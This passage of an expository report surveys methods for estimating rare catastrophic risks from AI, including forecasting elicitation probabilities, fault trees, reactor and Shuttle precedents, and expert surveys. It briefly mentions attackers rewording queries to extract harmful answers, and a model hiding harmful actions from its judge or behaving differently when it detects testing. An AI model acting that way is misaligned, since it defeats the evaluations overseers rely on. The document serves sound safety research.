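But the misses could be very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these errors must involve tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

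For most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the harmful information. They can calculate this quickly without sampling any answers, but it leaves out the many other ways a model can word the same information. They therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checking for a telltale keyword. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

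A developer can use these forecasts to learn that a failure is likely before it happens, but they are not upper bounds. A 95% upper bound should be too low in at most one case out of 20, and these forecasts were too low in one out of three. A developer could multiply every forecast by a safety factor, but would have to choose the factor using cases where the true answer is known, and those cases are much smaller than real deployments.

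Jones and colleagues expect forecasting for billions of queries to need only "slightly more extrapolation". That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and their worst-query tests cover at most a thousandfold one. They chose the exponential form partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve during training. If the true tail has a different shape, the line they extrapolate will bend. They suggest checking other shapes and adding uncertainty estimates to the forecasts.

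### Making the rare answer common

Fitting the line requires elicitation probabilities for the test queries, and counting harmful answers is a slow way to estimate them. If a query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, 1,000 answers have a 90% chance of including no harmful one. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, in which the rare event is common, and weights each sample to correct for the difference.

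Angell and colleagues draw answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers much more often. Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, and $Q(y)$ the probability that the copy does. Both are easy to calculate, because a language model assigns a probability to every text it could write. The estimate from $k$ answers is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\,h(y_i),$$

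where $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the copy gives a harmful answer half the time, and is 5,000 times more likely than the original to give each of these answers. Then 1,000 draws from the copy produce about 500 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/5,000, so the estimate is about 1 in 10,000. Its standard error is about 3% of the estimate.

In experiments, this method matched estimates from 10,000 direct answers using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method worked for harmful requests and for innocent questions where the failure was flattery or invented facts.

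Angell and colleagues excluded from the comparison any query for which none of the 10,000 direct answers was harmful. The direct answers therefore can't confirm their smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

Importance sampling is correct on average, but a single run can be badly wrong if the copy rarely gives some kind of harmful answer that the original gives. Most runs then miss those answers and underestimate the risk, while an occasional run includes one with an enormous weight and overestimates it. A single run may show no sign of the problem. Building the copy also requires access to the model's learned parameters, so only the developer can use the method on a closed model.

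Angell and colleagues also forecast the risk from queries outside the test. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the probability that the worst of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

They had another AI model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, which gave 7,725 queries. They accurately predicted the worst-case risk in 70% of these queries from the other 30%, chosen at random. This is a weaker test than the one by Jones and colleagues, because the 70% was only a little over twice as large as the 30% and contained rewordings of the same requests.

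### Estimating failures that nobody can find

All of these methods need examples of the failure. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, is trying to estimate the probability of failures for which nobody can find an example. The group's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines the problem as estimating the probability that a random input from a given distribution will cause a model to produce an output that triggers a detector for catastrophic outputs. The group wants to estimate this probability by analysing the model's internal workings.

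Hash functions show why it might be possible to estimate the probability of an output without finding an input that produces it. A hash function scrambles any input into a string of fixed length, and for a good one, no feasible search can find an input that produces a chosen string. But we can still estimate how often that string appears by treating the output as random. For a 256-bit hash, the estimate is 1 in $2^{256}$.

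The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example closer to AI. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds one time in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Direct sampling would need about $10^{18}$ samples to observe one, but about three million samples are enough to estimate each condition's frequency.

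The result depends heavily on independence, as in the case of two safeguards that share a flaw. Without evidence of independence, the three frequencies give an upper bound of one in a million, a trillion times higher than the result that assumes it.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reports the first experimental comparison of such methods on language models. Wu and Hilton fed random sequences of words or characters to tiny models with one, two or four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would predict a particular next word. They ran about four billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, then limited each method to about 65,000 runs to estimate them.

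One group of methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the word, and another fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated from it. The best extrapolation method split each internal state into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 real states into over four billion artificial ones. Both groups did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling did best, even though extrapolation was supposed to make searching for failing inputs unnecessary.

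Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because many of the estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would know these probabilities in real use. In their tests on the same kind of model, searching for inputs often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest words, while recombining internal states tended to overestimate.

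Parulekar and Liu's alternative divides a very rare event into a series of more likely steps. It keeps the simulated internal states that come closest to producing the target word, generates new ones near them, and repeats. If each step keeps a tenth of the states, nine steps reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. This method was more accurate than the older internal method on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could score better because it usually overestimated. Overestimating is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show how large an estimate must be to be safe.

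The group's main later result uses no samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a known distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer of a simple neural network changes it, tracking averages, spreads and some finer corrections. In one test, the method used about as much computing as 5,695 samples and estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 to within 30%. Plain sampling with the same amount of computing would usually produce no events that rare, so it could not give a useful estimate.

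These networks were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs were drawn from a normal distribution. Some versions of the method did worse than sampling when the network had eight hidden layers instead of two or four. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction, with trained networks as the much harder second step. Training creates patterns that the current method ignores. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of the center's researchers, lists what else is missing, including ways to describe those patterns and to handle real inputs, which we know only through examples. The researcher adds that the center doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of the first of these problems.

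Even a working method of this kind would produce an estimate, not an upper bound, because it assumes independence wherever it finds no connection. The group gives the example of a network that calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of its input twice and checks that the two answers agree, which they always do. A method that analyses one layer at a time can miss the connection and treat the answers as two coin flips, which agree half the time. If a catastrophe required 20 such checks to succeed, it would be certain to happen, but the method would estimate its probability at about one in a million.

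The group accepts that accurate estimates are computationally infeasible in general. It hopes for estimates good enough to reveal a model that sometimes *deliberately* causes a catastrophe, a more modest goal than a guaranteed upper bound on the probability.

### From a harmful output to a catastrophe

We can turn any of these estimates into a bound for real use only if we know that real queries resemble the test queries. If some may not, we have to add their share of all queries to the bound, just as we would add our doubt about any other assumption.

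When Angell and colleagues reworded requests without trying to make them more dangerous, the elicitation probability often changed by several powers of ten. For the request to Phi-4 with an estimate of 5 in a trillion, one of the 25 rewordings had an estimate of 1.5 in 1,000, which is 300 million times higher. A test of only the original wording would have been almost useless for predicting what happens when other people word the same request differently.

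Users also adapt, but the simulated attackers in the study by Jones and colleagues wrote their queries independently and didn't learn from refusals. A real attacker can repeat a query that works once in 1,000 tries, and has a 95% chance of at least one success after 3,000 tries. An attacker who finds a better wording can publish it, and a query that was too rare to appear in any test may then arrive thousands of times a day. The relevant number for such attackers is the highest elicitation probability among all possible queries, which a sample from a fixed distribution can't bound.

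The judge can also make errors. False alarms make the measured rate too high, which leaves an upper bound valid but less useful. Missed harms can make the bound false. The Alignment Research Center worries most about a model that is more capable than its judge and chooses harmful actions the judge cannot recognise. The measured rate would then be zero whatever the true rate was. A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, so its test results may not apply to real use.

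Even a perfect bound on harmful outputs would not bound the number of deaths. One of the 19 target sentences in the study by Jones and colleagues answers a historical question about which strain of anthrax a Japanese cult used. A chatbot can produce that sentence without anyone being hurt. A dangerous answer kills people only if it is correct, someone wants to use it and has the skill and materials, and nobody stops them in time. The output tests measure none of these conditions. They also cover only single answers, so they can't detect harm that builds up over a long task or between interacting agents.

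Suppose a chatbot service handles a billion queries a day and gives one harmful answer per million. That makes 365,000 harmful answers a year, or about 1.5 million in four years. If none of them has led to an incident with 100,000 deaths, the rule of three puts the chance that a harmful answer leads to one at no more than about 2 in a million. That bound still allows an average of up to 0.75 such incidents a year, or up to a 53% chance of at least one.

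We get the same 53% from four years without such an incident, using no information about harmful answers. Measuring the output rate more precisely wouldn't change it. If the true rate were half as high, there would have been half as many harmful answers without an incident, and the upper bound on the probability that a harmful answer causes one would double.

If the developer cut harmful answers to a tenth of their past level, the annual upper bound would fall to about 7%, as long as the remaining answers were no more dangerous on average than before. They may be more dangerous, because the people who still get harmful answers from a safer model are likely to be the most determined.

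## Building a probability from scenarios and failure chains

A dangerous chatbot answer leads to deaths only if several other things also go wrong. Engineers have a similar problem with reactors and rockets, which rarely fail completely but contain thousands of parts that fail fairly often. They use probabilistic risk assessment to calculate the probability of a disaster that nobody has yet seen. They list the failures that would together cause the disaster, find out how often each one happens, and combine the numbers.

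### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards to its causes, while an event tree starts from a first mishap and works forwards through everything that could stop it from getting worse. NASA traces fault trees to American aerospace and missile programmes of the early 1960s.

Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in ten years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. In the fault tree for "no backup power", an AND gate joins the two generators, because both have to fail. If the failures are independent, we multiply them and get 1 in 10,000. (An OR gate is for systems that fail when any one part fails, and there we add the probabilities if they are small.) The event tree then follows the outage forwards. Suppose that when the generators fail, the crew is too slow to restore power one time in ten. The annual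 probability of core damage is

$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

Analysts can estimate these inputs from only a few years of the plant's outages, generator tests and drills, yet the result describes an event expected once in a million years.

Now suppose that one outage in 100 comes from a flood that also disables both generators and keeps the crew away. This adds a path with an annual probability of 1/10 × 1/100, or 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times higher than the earlier answer. A third generator would reduce the earlier answer to 1 in 100 million a year, but it would not reduce the risk from the flood.

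Analysts allow for shared causes. A common rule of thumb assumes that a fixed share of each part's failures, often around 10%, will also disable its twin. With that share, both generators fail about once in 900 attempts instead of once in 10,000. The share is hard to choose because the joint failures needed to estimate it are rare.

Real accidents show how odd a shared cause can be. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was checking for air leaks with a candle and set fire to the insulation around cables. The cables served many separate safety systems, and the fire disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling. At Fukushima in 2011, the earthquake cut the outside power, and the tsunami it caused then flooded most of the backup generators.

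### Reactors: one core melt in 20,000 years?

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT analysed two American plants and estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. In their summary, they wrote that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, roughly as often as a meteorite would.

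In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but couldn't tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, and thought it had greatly understated its margins of error. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a stuck valve let cooling water escape and operators who misunderstood the situation cut back the emergency supply. Rasmussen's team had listed small leaks and human error among the main sources of risk, so they had identified the right kind of accident, whether or not their total probability was accurate.

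The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about a quarter of them in the United States. If the 1975 figure held everywhere, we would expect one core melt so far. The actual number depends on what we count.

| What counts as an accident | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the 1975 figure is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island only, US reactors | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |
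| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| The same, with Fukushima's three melted cores counted separately | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| The same, plus four smaller melts of 1966–1980 | 9 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 900,000 |

Counting five accidents instead of three changes the verdict on the 1975 estimate from "unlucky, perhaps" to "almost certainly wrong". But the last column assumes that melts are independent, and a single tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. Three is therefore the fairer count for that test, while five better describes how often reactors are lost. Defenders of the estimate can also exclude Chernobyl, a Soviet design unlike either plant in the study, but they can't easily exclude Fukushima, whose reactors belonged to the same family as one of the two. The rate also depends on when the count stops. With five melts, it was about 1 in 2,900 in 2011, just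 after the Fukushima accident, and has since fallen to 1 in 4,000 after fifteen years with no more melts.

By any of these counts, the observed rate is three to nine times the estimate. That is respectably close for an estimate nobody could check at the time. But a regulator who had treated the estimate as an upper bound would have been too confident, as the Lewis group warned.

### The Space Shuttle

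An analysis in the 1960s put the Apollo programme's chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home at less than 5%. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) describe how such pessimistic results turned NASA away from this kind of risk assessment. Six of the seven attempted landings succeeded, so risk estimates based on failure chains can also be too high.

NASA's managers preferred engineering judgement for the Shuttle, and put the chance of a flight ending in disaster at 1 in 100,000. Challenger broke up in January 1986, on the 25th flight. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the figure nearer 1 in 100. He pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The chance of losing one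 in the first 25 flights was 1 in 4,000 by the managers' estimate and 22% by the engineers', so the accident shifted the odds in the engineers' favour by a factor of almost 900.

Counting past failures would have given a better estimate than the managers' from the start. The launch range's safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs and that extra care might achieve slightly better than 1 in 100. He also collected failure estimates for the same main engines from four sources: 1 in 10,000 from the manufacturer's engineers, 1 in 300 from NASA's engineers, 1 in 100,000 from NASA's managers, and 1 or 2 in 100 from an outside consultant.

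Feynman also described how NASA misread its near misses. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in a booster to a depth of one third of its radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut to the depth of a full radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". But the engineers hadn't designed the seals to erode at all. Any erosion showed that NASA didn't understand the conditions inside the joint, so it had no reason to expect the erosion on the next flight to stop at a third.

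NASA used probabilistic risk assessment much more after Challenger. A 1995 assessment estimated the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 130 per flight. Columbia broke up in 2003, after foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. When the programme ended in 2011, it had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, NASA analysts used their latest risk model and the lessons of thirty years of flights to recalculate the risk at earlier milestones. They put it at about 1 in 9 per flight at the start of the programme, compared with 1 in 90 at the end. The early figure is more than 10,000 times the managers' estimate and about ten times the engineers'. It may be somewhat too high, since it implies only about a 6% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. Even so, it shows how much a failure chain can miss when it includes only known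 failures. The later model included the failures that destroyed Challenger and Columbia because those accidents had revealed them.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), a follow-up with the same main title, found that the risk changed in steps rather than falling smoothly, and sometimes rose when the programme gave up safety margin for performance.

### A chain of premises about AI

The best-known failure chain for AI comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as hacking or military strategy, and that plan with an understanding of what power would let them do. The chain has six steps, all of which must happen by 2070, and Carlsmith gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened.

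| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
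| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe here means a drastic and lasting loss of what humanity could have achieved. People might survive it, so the 5% is not a probability of extinction.

The inputs are one person's degrees of belief, whereas a reactor analyst would have pump records. Small changes to the inputs compound. Raising the probability of every step by ten percentage points (and the last to 100%) gives 13%, while lowering every step by ten points gives 1.6%. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave answers from about 1% to about 40%, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He also calls the product a lower bound for catastrophes of this kind, because such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true.

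In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky objects to the whole approach. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%. Yudkowsky argues that people don't revise their picture of the world enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have gone through, and that they forget possible other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities close to 100%, so listing more stages drives the product towards zero. Ten stages at 80% each give 11%, and twenty give 1%.

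Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct mathematics, though, and some replies to Yudkowsky say his complaint is really about doing it badly. One participant in a forecasting tournament recalled that the top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. Carlsmith acknowledges the danger and notes that an argument with few steps can leave unstated some conditions that a longer one would spell out. He restated his own argument in three steps and again got about 5%, but this is weak reassurance because he had deliberately made the versions agree.

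The bias can also run the other way. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's chain, in which every step must happen for a catastrophe, with an argument by Nate Soares in which any one of several failures is enough. If survival requires six independent successes at 80% each, the chance of catastrophe is 74%. Equally moderate-looking inputs can therefore give 5% or 74%, depending on whether the default is assumed to be safety or disaster. Yudkowsky's warning about long lists applies to both approaches, and neither calculation shows which default is right.

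### What happens when the inputs are uncertain

The essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* keeps Carlsmith's structure but examines the effect of uncertainty about the inputs. It reports a survey in which 42 people interested in AI risk estimated probabilities for similar steps, assuming that someone invents human-level general AI. Multiplying the average answers for each step gave 18.7%.

The essay then uses a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord applied to the question of why we see no aliens. A computer picks one respondent's answer to the first question, another's answer to the second, and so on, then multiplies them. It repeats this 5,000 times. Each product is the level of risk in one possible world, and in about half of these worlds the risk is below 3%. A typical value, the geometric mean of the odds, is 1.6%.

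The drop happens because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a step at 100% doesn't raise the product. With six questions, there are six chances to draw a very low number.

This point about the shape of the distribution is sound, but 1.6% is a poor summary of the risk. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a world with a 0.1% risk or one with a 20% risk. Our chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average, about 10%, while the geometric mean is about 1.4%. The ordinary average of the essay's simulated worlds was close to 10%. The geometric mean was also sensitive to a few respondents, and removing extreme answers raised it to about 7%.

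The random draws also separate each respondent's answers from one another. Someone who thinks AI will be hard to make safe may also think it will be hard to contain, but the method treats those beliefs as unrelated. This is the same mistake as treating two generators in one basement as independent, and the essay concedes that the results are "incredibly brittle" to it.

An upper bound depends on the high end of the distribution. About 5% of the simulated worlds had a risk of 50% or more, so anyone who accepted everything else in the essay and wanted to be 95% confident of a ceiling would have to set it at around 50%.

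### Risk models for AI systems

Researchers have since tried to replace the single chain with methods closer to engineering practice. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain why they couldn't copy the nuclear method directly. An analyst can divide a power grid into transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network this way. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never anticipated. The researchers compare the task to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

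In their framework, assessors work through a list of a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. For each combination that looks dangerous, they trace the steps forwards to the harm and backwards from the harm to its causes. They then place the likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

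The bands avoid the false precision of exact decimals, but uncertainty grows quickly when an assessment combines them. If each of six steps has a probability within a factor-of-ten band, the product could lie anywhere within a factor of a million. The assessment is mainly useful for finding hazards and for showing critics which assumption to challenge. Wisakanto and colleagues themselves say that no current method can guarantee safety.

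SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, has built scenario models with more data behind them, chiefly for cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues describe how each model combines estimates of how often people attempt an attack, how likely they are to complete every step, and how much damage a success causes. The modellers first use historical records to estimate these numbers for attackers without AI. They then ask experts, or language models playing the part of experts, how much each number would change if attackers used an AI with a given score on a test of hacking ability. A computer draws many values from the resulting ranges to produce a distribution of annual damage.

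An invented example shows why modest help matters. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, and each attack requires four steps that each have a 50% chance of success. About 63 attacks succeed. If AI raises the chance of success at each step to 60% and doubles the number of attempts, about 260 succeed, roughly four times as many.

Most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. A language model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose we think a new language model is equally likely to have a 90% or a 30% chance of success at each of the four steps. The average for each step is 60%, and treating the steps as unrelated gives a 13% chance of completing the attack. The correct figure is 33%, because a model that succeeds at one step is more likely to succeed at the others.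 Modelling these links is laborious, since ten inputs have 45 pairs. The risk models also describe a single point in time, while attackers and defenders adapt to each other.

The 22 experts at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper concluded that a model may work as a *lower* bound on total risk, because it covers only the scenarios its builders chose. A regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough needs an upper bound. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue that blocking one step towards extinction stops only the pathways that depend on it, and that a weakness in shared institutions may open several others. They set out what would have to fail for extinction to occur, including people's ability to survive and rebuild, but decline to give a probability.

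Checking the models is even harder, because nobody has a record of the catastrophes they describe, whereas flood modellers can compare their results with flood records. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model separately and measuring how much the answer changes when an input changes. These checks can expose a badly built model, but a model that passes them could still be wrong.

Several models may rank two safeguards the same way by how much each reduces risk, even when the models' estimates of total risk differ widely. A developer can act on that ranking without knowing the total, much as the Reactor Safety Study could direct attention to small leaks before anyone knew whether its overall risk estimate was right.

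### Events that nobody has imagined

A tree can't contain a branch that nobody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, treat this as the central obstacle to estimating catastrophic risk from advanced AI. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that haven't happened, and those that nobody has imagined. If $\lambda$ is the expected number of catastrophes per year, then

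$$\lambda = \lambda_{\text{observed}} + \lambda_{\text{imagined}} + \lambda_{\text{unimagined}}.$$

An analyst who relies on past events includes only the first term. For AI catastrophes that term is zero, whatever the true total.

The proposed remedy, "dark speculation", borrows from terrorism insurance. In 2024 a US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, set off at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday in a light wind from the southwest. No such attack had happened, but the detail let each insurer work out which of its customers the radioactive cloud would reach. In dark speculation, one team would regularly write scenarios of AI catastrophes in similar detail, and insurance underwriters would give each a probability and a cost. Decision-makers would summarise the results, and the teams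 would repeat the process.

The separation between the teams matters because people who have just invented a disaster scenario are poor judges of how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues also expect detailed scenarios to curb both alarm and complacency. A vague fear of an AI-designed weapon is hard to assess, but a detailed scenario shows each point at which someone would have to get materials or escape notice.

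But detail also creates a problem, because the chance of that exact bomb, on that corner, at that hour, is practically zero. The underwriter has to price a range of similar attacks, and the answer depends on how wide a range the scenario represents. Insurers in the Atlanta exercise were asked to estimate losses but not probabilities, so the exercise provides no precedent for the harder task of estimating probabilities.

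Each round adds some previously unimagined events, which makes the estimate more complete but puts no limit on what remains. The species-counting method of Li and colleagues can put an upper limit on the probability of unseen failures in a coding agent because the test sessions are a random sample of real use. Scenarios are not a random sample of possible futures, so if ten writers in a row produce nothing new, they may have covered all the possibilities or may simply have drawn on the same sources.

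### When the argument itself is wrong

Even a complete tree may be based on a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated probability is conditional on the calculation being sound. The formula for doubtful assumptions from the start of the report therefore applies to any such calculation. The total risk is the risk if the calculation is sound plus the risk if it isn't, each weighted by the probability of that case.

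Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. We think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost none of the total comes from the report's calculation, so it would hardly change if the report's figure were a tenth of the size.

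The Shuttle managers' estimate shows the same effect with larger numbers. Someone who was 90% sure of the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, and gave the other 10% to the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, should have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000.

Most reports probably have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of medical journals that estimated between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they have strong reasons to be careful. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

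They divide the possible flaws into three kinds, so that an assessor can look for each. The background theory may be inadequate, as it was for the Japanese earthquake maps. The modeler may apply a good theory badly, for instance by leaving out a tsunami. Or someone may make a mistake in the calculation, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

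A flaw in the argument behind a moderate risk estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. When the estimate is below one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to fears that particle colliders could destroy the Earth, and quotes a physicist who spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. Even if all the physics is right, no human argument is reliable enough to justify that number as a total probability.

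For AI, the formula affects low estimates far more than high ones. If there is a 20% chance that Carlsmith's argument for a 5% risk is seriously wrong, and we know nothing about the risk in that case, the total lies between 4% and 24%. With the same 20% doubt, a claimed risk of one in a billion could be anything up to 20%.

A second argument can reduce the doubt, but, as with a second safeguard, it helps less if it shares flaws with the first. Two safety arguments for the same AI system may both assume that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and even a tenth of the flaws in one are also in the other, the chance that both are flawed is about 1 in 10,000. Adding the second argument then reduces the chance of failure by a factor of ten, instead of the factor of a thousand it would provide if their flaws were independent.

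## What experts and forecasters say, and how the question shapes the answer

Failure chains for AI need numbers that nobody has measured, so someone has to estimate them. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get such estimates from people with relevant knowledge. For worst-case AI outcomes, it has produced median estimates from 0.0001% to 50%. Much of that range comes from differences in who answered, which event they had in mind and how the organisers asked the question.

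### Weighting experts by their test scores

A plain average gives the worst expert as much influence as the best. The mathematician Roger Cooke designed an alternative, the classical model, which analysts have used for nuclear accidents, volcanoes and melting ice sheets. Each expert estimates the unknown quantities and ten or more test quantities from the same field, whose true values only the analyst knows. For each quantity, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

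The calibration score, $C$, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. With 20 test questions, the true value should fall outside the range about twice. If it falls outside eight times, bad luck is a poor excuse, since that would happen to a well-calibrated expert only about once in 2,400 tests. The information score, $I$, is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is

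$$w = C \times I,$$

or zero if $C$ is below a chosen cut-off. Suppose a cautious expert scores 0.4 for calibration and 1.5 for information, while a confident one scores 0.0004 and 3. Even without a cut-off, the cautious expert gets 99.8% of the total weight.

Abigail Colson and Cooke checked the method on 33 professional studies in 2017. The weighted combination beat a plain average in 32 of them when scored on the same questions used to set the weights. In a fairer test, they set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored the result on the rest, and the weighted combination did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Robert Clemen had earlier checked 14 studies and found no significant advantage from weighting.

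In the fairer test, weighting did better than the plain average because its ranges were much narrower, although its calibration was somewhat worse. That suits someone who wants a precise estimate, but not someone who wants an upper bound, because a bound fails when the true value falls outside the range.

Applying the method to AI catastrophe also requires suitable test questions. Analysts could ask about next year's AI test scores, but would then have to assume that people who predict those well are also better at judging extinction risk.

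### Anonymous rounds and open debate

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, relies on discussion instead of tests. Experts answer anonymously and give their reasons, read a summary from the organisers, and can then revise their answers over several rounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that anonymity limits the pull of high-status members, and that repeated rounds can remove disagreements caused by misread definitions. But closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy. If ten people see the group's average and each moves halfway towards it, their answers will agree more closely even though nobody has learned anything about AI.

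Some forecasting tournaments pay participants and have them debate their forecasts. The best known is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Superforecasters are generalists who have forecast accurately in past tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams. The organisers paid for persuasive explanations and, on questions that would stay open for decades, for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

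The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. For AI-caused extinction by 2030, the medians were 0.02% and 0.0001%, a 200-fold difference. Experts also gave higher figures for other dangers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, their median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6%, compared with 1% for superforecasters.

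Four months of discussion changed neither side's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this hard to explain if participants were weighing evidence impartially. It makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe when no outcome will soon show whether they were wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

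In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, initially gave a median probability of 0.10% to an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The 11 concerned participants, all experts, gave a median of 25%. After eight weeks the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said that their views had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments.

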